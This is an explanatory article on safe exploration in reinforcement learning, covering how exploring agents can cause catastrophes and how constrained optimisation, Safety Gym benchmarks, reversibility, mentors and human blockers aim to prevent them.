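# Safe exploration: avoiding catastrophic actions while reinforcement learning agents explore

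## What is the safe exploration problem?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a reinforcement learning agent learn by trial and error without any trial causing a catastrophe, meaning an outcome so bad, or so hard to reverse, that later learning cannot make up for it. Researchers have worked on versions of the problem since at least the 1990s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is still open. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning agents in the real world.

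### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. Amodei and colleagues use a robot that cleans an office as their running example. The robot's state at each step includes where it stands, where the dirt is and how much water is left in the bucket. It takes an action, such as driving forward or lowering the mop, which changes the state and brings a reward, perhaps one point for each patch of floor it cleans. The agent's policy, often a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one night's cleaning.

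OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, states the goal as a search for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return. With discounting, the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\tau$ is an episode that results from following $\pi$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible episodes, and an average can look excellent while one episode in ten thousand ends with the robot on fire.

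A reinforcement learning agent sees only the reward for the action it took and isn't told which action would have been right. If a cleaning robot earns a few points with a dry brush and from then on always does what has earned the most reward so far, it will never find out that a wet mop earns more. So it has to explore, which means trying actions that don't look best given what it knows, to learn what they do. Most experiments with a wet mop are harmless, but putting it into an electrical socket is dangerous, and a robot that knows nothing about sockets can't tell the difference beforehand. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of learning methods for robot control, describes the same problem, in which the learner has to choose inputs with unpredictable consequences because it has no other way to learn about them.

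### How common exploration rules treat danger

The simplest widely used exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random from all available actions. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10%, there are four actions, and one of them destroys the robot. The agent then picks the fatal action on 0.10 × 1/4 = 2.5% of steps. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.975^{100}$, or about 8%.

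Turning $\varepsilon$ down buys time and little else. At 1% the robot has a 78% chance of lasting 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps the figure is 8% again. Nor does it help for the agent to know better. The random draw takes no account of estimated values, so an agent that had somehow already learned that the fourth action is fatal would go on choosing it at the same rate. (The sum assumes that the fatal action is available in every state, which is harsh, and that the agent's non-random choices are never fatal, which for a beginner is generous.)

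The agent in *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) explores without choosing actions at random. It keeps a model of its environment that initially assumes every action in every state returns the maximum possible reward. It follows the best policy under that model and corrects the model as observations come in. With this optimism, the agent provably achieves near-optimal average reward in polynomial time. In the four-action world, the same optimism leads the agent to take the fatal action if the three harmless ones return less than the maximum reward, because the model still assigns the maximum to the action it hasn't tried.

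*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that guarantees for exploration algorithms usually require that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. But most physical systems would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount.

More capable exploration may make the problem worse. An epsilon-greedy agent takes one random action and then returns to its usual behaviour, so it rarely gets far from what it already does. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built an agent that explores more persistently. Its network has several output "heads", each with its own estimate of the value of actions. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it until the episode ends. They tested the agent on a chain of $N$ states, with a modest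 reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. For any method without such sustained exploration, the expected learning time is at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes, which is more than half a million for a chain of 30 states. Their agent's learning time grew gradually as the chain got longer.

Suppose the far end holds a cliff instead of a prize, and reaching it takes ten particular departures from habit in a row. The epsilon-greedy agent above makes all ten with a probability of $0.025^{10}$, about one in ten quadrillion. An agent that follows a mistaken head for a whole episode can walk there on its first attempt. Amodei and colleagues warned of this kind of case when they wrote that a coherent bad policy could be "more insidious than mere random actions". They offered it as a possibility and ran no experiment, and Osband and colleagues measured speed of learning and reward, not harm.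 Still, the mechanism is hard to dispute, because the same persistence that helps an agent find distant rewards can also lead it to distant hazards.

### Why designers cannot simply list the dangers

Much RL research has used settings where exploration does no real harm. In an Atari game, a bad exploratory action loses some points or causes a collision with an enemy. In the real world, a bad action can fly a robot helicopter into the ground or make an industrial control system do serious damage. It may destroy the agent or leave it in a trap, a state from which it can never get back to good outcomes.

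Safe exploration remains a problem even when the reward function is correct. The function may already include an enormous penalty for putting a wet mop in a socket, but the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. By contrast, two other problems on the 2016 list, harmful side effects and reward hacking (earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose), come from a wrong objective.

An agent can often avoid dangerous exploration with very little prior knowledge. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a person who can learn about tigers by buying a tiger or by buying a book, and note that it takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see which is safer. The person needs only a rough idea of which ways of learning are dangerous, but epsilon-greedy and R-max have no way to use such an idea.

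In practice, engineers hard-code safeguards. The designers of an RL helicopter can program a collision-avoidance sequence that overrides the policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, for instance by spinning the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. For an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible failures is probably too long for anyone to write. Even for the helicopter, a general method for safe exploration would save a good deal of custom engineering.

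They did not propose such a method. They called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and described six routes that earlier work had taken:

- Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent maximises, from average reward to something that gives more weight to rare disasters, such as the worst case or the variance of the outcome. In 2016 researchers had yet to test these methods with deep neural networks.
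- Demonstrations from an expert can replace much of the exploration, or supply a baseline policy from which the agent strays only a little.
- Simulation lets the agent crash for free. Since no simulator captures everything, the agent would learn about danger there and then explore more cautiously in reality.
- Bounded exploration keeps the agent in a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because there is time to rescue it.
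- Trusted policy oversight permits only those actions from which a fallback policy, one that designers already trust to be safe, could recover. The helicopter may dive as long as the fallback policy can pull it out in time.
- Human oversight means that the agent checks risky actions with a person. It may explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up, so it has to judge which actions are worth asking about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

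All of these except risk-sensitive criteria draw on knowledge that the agent did not get from its own exploration.

Amodei and colleagues called for experiments in a suite of toy environments where careless agents run into catastrophes, but with enough pattern to the catastrophes that a clever agent can predict and avoid them. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already offered this to some extent, but an agent could overfit to the particular dangers of one environment without learning about danger in general. The suite would therefore need to be broad, with conceptually distinct pitfalls, both physical and abstract. The eventual aim would be a single architecture that learns to avoid catastrophe in all of the environments. OpenAI released one collection of test tasks, Safety Gym, in 2019.

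### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

A year before *Concrete Problems*, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had divided the literature in two. Some methods change what the agent optimises. Others leave the objective alone and change how the agent explores. The main subtypes, with a drawback that the survey finds in each, are these:

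| What changes | Subtype | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Worst case | Maximise the return in the worst outcome | Very rare events dominate, so the agent becomes too pessimistic |
| Objective | Risk-sensitive | Trade return against a measure of risk, such as variance | Misses dangers early in learning |
| Objective | Constrained | Maximise return while another quantity stays within a limit | The right limit is hard to choose, and many such problems are intractable |
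| Exploration | Initial knowledge | Start from examples or an existing policy | Later exploration can still reach catastrophic states |
| Exploration | Demonstrations | Derive a policy offline from a teacher's recorded behaviour | No guidance in states the teacher never visited |
| Exploration | Teacher advice | A human or a simple controller supplies actions during learning | Advice may come too late, or require constant monitoring |
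| Exploration | Risk-directed | Use a learned estimate of risk to steer the choice of action | The estimate is poor until the agent has met the risk |

A small example by Matthias Heger, which the survey reproduces, shows how the objective changes which policy an agent chooses. One policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and another has $310 + 2\gamma$, so an agent that maximises the expected return chooses the first. But the first policy can return as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second never returns less than $310 + 2\gamma$. An agent that maximises the worst-case return therefore chooses the second, giving up one point on average.

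Danger is harder to quantify than this suggests. Geibel and Wysotzki devised a grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends if it enters an "error state". A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal, so penalizing variance does not steer the agent away from them. The worst-case objective is useless too, because the worst outcome is the same under every policy.

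The helicopter-hovering task in the 2009 RL competition is a good example of changing how an agent explores. The winners, Martín H. and Lope, used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and varies the better ones. They put copies of error-free teacher policies into the first generation and allowed only slight changes to them, so the search started and stayed close to competent flying.

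García and Fernández also conclude in their survey that no agent can entirely avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment without some external knowledge. An agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which learns the probability of ending in an error state, needs repeated visits to such states (helicopter crashes, say, or bankruptcies) before its estimate is useful. Eleven years after the survey, Vignola and colleagues start from the same premise about external knowledge: without structural assumptions about how the environment behaves, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

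### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

García and Fernández define safe RL as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which covers two different aims, staying safe during training and producing a policy that is safe afterward. Most of the worst-case and risk-sensitive methods in their survey are designed for the second aim and do not treat crashes during training as failures. They remark that the exploration strategy hardly matters for that purpose. This is reasonable if training takes place in a simulator, but a real helicopter must also avoid crashing during training.

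Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety during training does not ensure safety during deployment, or vice versa. An agent that learns while acting in its environment may take many unsafe actions before its policy settles. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, does no harm during training because it does not act. But its policy is often unsafe or overly cautious, partly because the recorded data do not match the environment where it is deployed.

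Vignola and colleagues define the stricter aim as a condition on every episode. Let $J_c(\pi_n)$ be the expected total cost of the agent's policy in episode $n$, where cost is a signal, separate from reward, that records unsafe events, and let $d$ be the highest expected total cost the designers will accept. Safe exploration requires $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every $n$, including the first episode, when the agent knows least. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, the usual formal setting for such limits, guarantee this limit only for the final trained policy.

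## Can limits on expected cost keep an agent safe while it learns?

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with a limit $d_i$ on its expected total $J_{c_i}(\pi)$, discounted in the same way as the return. The agent's problem is then

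$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

For the office robot, the reward might count clean patches and the cost might count collisions, with a limit of two collisions a night on average. If there are few states and actions and the designers know all the probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. An exploring agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to estimate its costs as it learns.

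### Why not put a penalty in the reward?

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained RL as the field's standard, rather than leaving the problem unconstrained and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision. Their main argument against penalties is that no one can tell before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe during training.

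OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test environments that came with this proposal, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained RL, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

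The range of workable penalties can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle that lay partly outside a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Ray and colleagues also argue that a limit on cost suits safety requirements, because once cost is low enough, reducing it further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for harms like scuffed walls but harder to accept for a catastrophe, where the only sensible limit is zero or very close to it.

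### How the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty

The Lagrangian method automates the search for the right fine. For a single cost, it replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_c(\pi) - d \right)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates the average reward and cost.
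2. The algorithm changes the policy slightly to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. It updates the price to $\max(0, \lambda + \alpha (J_c - d))$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The price therefore rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it.

Suppose the limit is 25, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. A batch with an average cost of 65 raises $\lambda$ by 0.4. If the average then drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls by only 0.1 per batch, so the agent is still penalized for danger for several batches after its average cost has dropped below the limit. The delay at the start is worse, because the agent receives no penalty for danger until its average cost has exceeded the limit.

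Starting with a high penalty multiplier is of limited help. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 on their simplest robot, which kept it within the limit but substantially reduced its reward. They also note that once the multiplier has fallen, the agent can learn a new behaviour faster than the multiplier can rise again. This happened with the ant, whose costs stayed near the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round of training, and then spiked.

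### Constrained policy optimization and its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit, including the early ones. CPO recalculates the price of cost from scratch at each update. It takes episodes from the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates two quantities for each action: its reward advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much more future reward the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and its cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, the same comparison for cost. It then looks for the new policy with the highest average reward advantage that meets two conditions:

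$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The left-hand condition keeps the estimated cost of the new policy within the limit, and the right-hand one keeps the update small. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ measures how far the action probabilities of the two policies differ, averaged over states, and $\delta$ is the step size. The update needs to be small because the estimates come from states that the old policy visits, and a very different policy would visit other states. If no update of the permitted size can bring the cost back within the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

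The estimates are imperfect even for small updates, so the true cost can still exceed the limit. Proposition 2 of the paper bounds the excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the worst expected cost advantage, the largest amount in any state by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost. Take a step size of 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. The permitted excess is

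$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the agent's discounted total cost can never exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. An agent that acted unsafely at every step would still be within the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

These are ordinary settings. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) ran CPO with the same discount and step size. The original CPO experiments used a discount of 0.995, at which the permitted excess grows to about 563, while the largest possible total is 200. The permitted excess shrinks only with the square root of the step size, so cutting the earlier 140 to 1.4 would take steps 10,000 times smaller. The proof also assumes exact values for costs and advantages, which in practice are estimated from samples.

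The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two tasks, running in a circle without leaving a safe zone and gathering apples while avoiding bombs. The simulated robots were a point mass, the ant and a simple humanoid. All three did the running task, but only the first two gathered apples, which made five combinations. CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five and followed it almost exactly with the point mass. A Lagrangian method with the same size of update usually finished within the limit but exceeded it during training.

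In four of the five, both methods constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This added a safety margin that helped CPO. Without it, CPO narrowly exceeded the true limit.

### Safety Gym

Until 2019, researchers tested such methods in different environments and with different measures of safety, so their results were hard to compare. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym as a common test. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and has to learn to walk. Each robot does three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of positions, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it pushes a box to a target.

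The hazards include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called "gremlins" that the robot must not touch. Each combination of robot and task comes in two levels of hazard density, making 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode so that the agent can't memorise a safe route. The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

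Ray and colleagues measure the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. The first two describe the policy at the end of training, while the cost rate covers the whole run, including the early mistakes that matter most for safe exploration. They admit that the cost rate is imperfect, since a run that swings between safe and dangerous policies can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can average out a bad start.

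They compared CPO with two standard RL algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and with Lagrangian versions of both. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with unconstrained PPO set to 1. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
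|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept 78.4% of PPO's return but also 59.3% of its violation of the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian kept only 33.1% of the return but cut the violation to 1.8% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that respects it, and by that rule the Lagrangian methods rank higher.

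This reversed the 2017 finding, and Achiam co-wrote both papers. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments are harder than the old ones. They also left out the learned safety margin from 2017, tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and ran only three random seeds per environment, so the gap may be smaller than it appears in their table. In the 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, on four navigation tasks with the same limit of 25, CPO's final average costs were between 25.0 and 33.3, and PPO-Lagrangian's were between 22.0 and 26.8.

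The results also varied widely by robot, which the averages hide. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return. With Doggo, it kept 0.054, and PPO-Lagrangian kept none. Doggo learned to walk with unconstrained algorithms but largely failed to with constrained ones, so part of the low cost came from a robot that hardly did its task. With CPO, Doggo did earn about half of PPO's return, but with slightly more constraint violation than with PPO.

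### What a satisfied limit allows

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode still allows a large number over a full training run. Point and Car trained for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so an agent that met the limit exactly throughout training would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long and could take 2.5 million. These totals might be tolerable if an unsafe step means scuffed furniture, but not if it means an injured person.

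Safety Gym also contains no true catastrophe. The robot carries on after every collision until the episode ends at 1,000 steps, so the benchmark measures how often an agent makes mistakes that it survives.

Standard model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience, without a model that predicts what actions will do. Ray and colleagues write that such methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them" if they lack a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm can reuse. PPO, TRPO and CPO all discard old experience after each update, so once an agent stops behaving unsafely, it has no examples of danger left to learn from. Ray and colleagues therefore single out methods with memory or a learned model of the environment as the most interesting to try next.

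### Do constraints only move the specification problem?

Everything so far assumes that the cost function is right. Critics of constrained RL object that it moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They see no obvious reason why designers who can't write a correct reward function would do better with a cost function. If the designers forget a danger, the agent can satisfy every constraint and still do harm.

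Ray and colleagues accept that designers still have to specify costs, but reply that techniques for learning a reward function from human data, such as people's choices between two examples of behaviour, can learn a cost function too. The researchers also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over between tasks. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product needs a new reward, but can keep the same cost for striking a human.

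The point about transfer is good, but they did not test it. In Safety Gym the environment gives the agent a correct cost at every step, so the results show how well algorithms limit a given cost, but not whether anyone can write or learn a correct cost function. The reply also works best for dangers that people can already name. The designers of the power grid in the first section can't list all the ways it might fail, and the agent would incur no cost for a failure they left out.

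### Newer methods for rare disasters and training-time costs

An average cost can hide a rare disaster, just as an average return can. If an agent takes no unsafe steps in 39 episodes, but all 1,000 of its steps in the fortieth are unsafe, its average cost is 25, which satisfies the Safety Gym limit.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) treats low total cost over training and few episodes with very high cost as goals in their own right. The method changes how an existing algorithm updates its policy. It looks for the policy close to the current one that appears to perform worst, counting both reward and cost, works out which change would improve that policy, and applies the change to the current one. The reasoning is that an agent with little data can't be sure its policy is better than the nearby one, so it should prepare for the worse case.

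In a simplified one-state example, they show that this gives more weight to rare actions that turn out badly and less to rare actions that turn out well. For an action three standard deviations from the average and a search distance of 0.005, their formula gives about 30% more weight to a bad result and 24% less to a good one. But the distance that most often worked best in their experiments was 0.0001, which gives a bad result only about 4% more weight, so the example probably explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

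Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods, including CPO and a Lagrangian method. They tested it on two Safety Gym tasks, with a stricter limit of 10, and on two simulated walking robots, an ant and a two-legged walker, for which the cost was a fall. Over five training runs per setting, SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on every task. It raised training time on one task from 85 to 100 minutes. It also reduced the cost of the worst episodes. They report the 95th percentile of episode cost for the ant but the 80th for the walker, because the walker's 95th percentile stayed near one fall, so it still fell in at least one episode in twenty or so. In Safety Gym, a limit of 10 still allows 100,000 unsafe steps in ten million.

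CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, addresses the delay in the Lagrangian method. As soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, it adds an extra penalty to the multiplier without waiting for the multiplier to grow. This penalty increases with the size of the violation and is smaller when a slight change of policy would change the cost a lot, which reduces overshooting. On the PointGoal task, the agent got back within the limit in an average of 3.1 epochs (rounds of 20,000 steps), compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and had 66 violations compared with 112. On PointButton, it also recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian but had more violations, 104 compared with 83. Because the correction starts only after the agent exceeds the limit, CSPO shortens unsafe periods more than it prevents them.

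Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the limit on average cost with a limit on probability. The chance that an episode's total cost exceeds $\ell$ must be at most $\varepsilon$. An algorithm could estimate this chance by counting the episodes that go over, but if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a batch of 100 episodes will contain about one, and the estimate will jump around. Their method, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost over all episodes instead. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, the probability limit holds whenever

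$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu \le \ell$$

With a cost limit of 25, a 5% allowed probability of exceeding it and a standard deviation of 5, the average cost must stay below about 3.2. The agent with one disastrous episode in forty fails this test because its average cost is already 25 and its costs vary enormously.

Canary was the only method that reliably met the probability limit during training in all three test environments. It is conservative, though, because the inequality also rules out many policies that would meet the limit. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to the new constraint, but their bound still has the factor of $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator that made CPO's uninformative, with the discount now applied to cost. It doesn't account for estimation errors either. Canary also calculates its mean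 and standard deviation from episodes the agent has already run, so neither reflects a kind of disaster that has never happened.

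## Can an agent avoid a fatal mistake it has never made?

Suppose an agent faces two buttons it has never pressed. One gives high reward forever, the other destroys the agent, and nothing distinguishes them. However well the agent reasons, if it presses one, it will be destroyed half the time. It could press neither, if the environment allows that, but then it would never get the reward. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and concludes that no agent can be sure of high reward without some further assumption.

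So the agent needs knowledge it did not gain by trial and error. This might come from a map, a teacher, or a resemblance between these buttons and others it has pressed.

### Why an agent that rules nothing out is doomed

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a harsher result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This requirement is weak enough that even an agent in a trap meets it, because nothing better is available from inside the trap.

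Their theorem states that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated". An agent is incapacitated if, after some point, no recognisable situation ever again gives it even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. This is a poor form of safety, because a person or an autopilot in this condition would have lost most of its abilities. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever.

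The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action seven times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the eighth try brings maximal reward forever.
2. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to make the eighth try. The same argument then applies to the ninth, so the agent tries everything infinitely often.
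3. If some course of action keeps offering a chance of destruction of at least $\varepsilon$, the agent survives $k$ tries with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%.

The theorem concerns infinite time and does not show how soon the catastrophe would happen. Designers can also avoid its conclusion by not requiring asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues do this with an agent called Mentee, which only has to do as well as a mentor.

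Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outscored its mentor, though it deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps. The safety guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so a wrong belief can still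 lead it into a trap when it acts alone.

### Exploring only where the agent can get back

Moldovan and Abbeel build safety on reversibility. A novice helicopter pilot lifts off by a few centimetres and lands again, and a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift out. In their definition, an exploration policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\left(\text{reach } s_0 \;\middle|\; \text{follow } \pi_o \text{ until time } T, \text{ then } \pi_r\right) \ge \delta$$

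where $s_0$ is the home state and $T$ is a random time at which someone recalls the agent. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

A single return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent knows that one of two roads leads out of a valley, but not which one. A way home certainly exists, but an agent that has to commit to one road gets home only half the time.

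Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They replace the possible environments with their average and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent returns home. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state. It then picks the most informative exploration policy whose lower bound stays above $\delta$. In simulations that included Martian terrain, the algorithm explored better than classical methods and handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

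The guarantee is only as reliable as the agent's initial beliefs. Those beliefs must also link places it has visited to places it hasn't, so that slipping on one slope gives it evidence about a similar slope ahead. Without such links, the agent could learn that a place is dangerous only by going there.

Reversibility is also an imperfect stand-in for safety. A spacecraft that must always be able to return to orbit will never land on Mars, though landing may be the purpose of its mission. The designers could designate the surface as a new home, but only if they already know that landing is a good idea. Conversely, a robot that knocks someone over can still drive back to its charging station. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. Irreparability is closer to what matters, but applying it requires a judgement about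 harm, which a map of reachable states doesn't contain.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

People can often supply that judgement. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games and stop every catastrophic action before it took effect. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty for the one it had proposed. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would miss fewer catastrophic actions, even though it would also block more harmless ones.

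Atari has no real catastrophes, so they invented one for each game:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the Road Runner agent still died 0.0001 times per frame, which would add up to 10,000 deaths over 100 million frames. Catastrophes in that game were more varied, and the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified.

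For comparison, the researchers trained agents with the penalty but without blocking any of their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in an episode, yet these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they kept forgetting the penalty and had to re-enter the forbidden zone to relearn it. The Blocker doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the zone by agents it wasn't trained on, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering.

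The method suits only a narrow range of problems. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent with a last-moment correction, which took no skill at the game. They estimate that overseeing an agent in some other Atari games would take years of human time. The environment must also run slowly enough for a person to react.

Cohen and colleagues point out that in a complex environment, a person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is long and strange, and yet may fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. A mentor who acts in the agent's place would avoid that sequence, but one who only blocks actions might not prevent it.

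Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce the human labour. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to interrupt a robot, what it should do instead and when to return control. A person can take over as a last resort.

### Plans that are safe under every plausible model

A designer who knows roughly how a machine responds to its controls can do without a constant overseer. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, starts from an approximate model of the environment's dynamics and a known bound on the model's error. It represents what it has learned with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. It then works as follows:

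1. Before training, the algorithm draws $M$ random samples from the Gaussian process. Each one is a complete guess about how the environment responds to every action.
2. Before each episode, it clips every guess to the range that the data so far allow.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps expected cost within the limit under every guess, with a small safety margin. The policy must also pass through enough uncertain territory to be informative.
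4. The agent runs this policy for one episode, and the algorithm updates its model with the results.
5. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends. The algorithm drops the requirement to be informative and returns the best remaining policy.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for all } m, \qquad J_{s_n}(\pi, \mu_n) \ge d_\sigma^n$$

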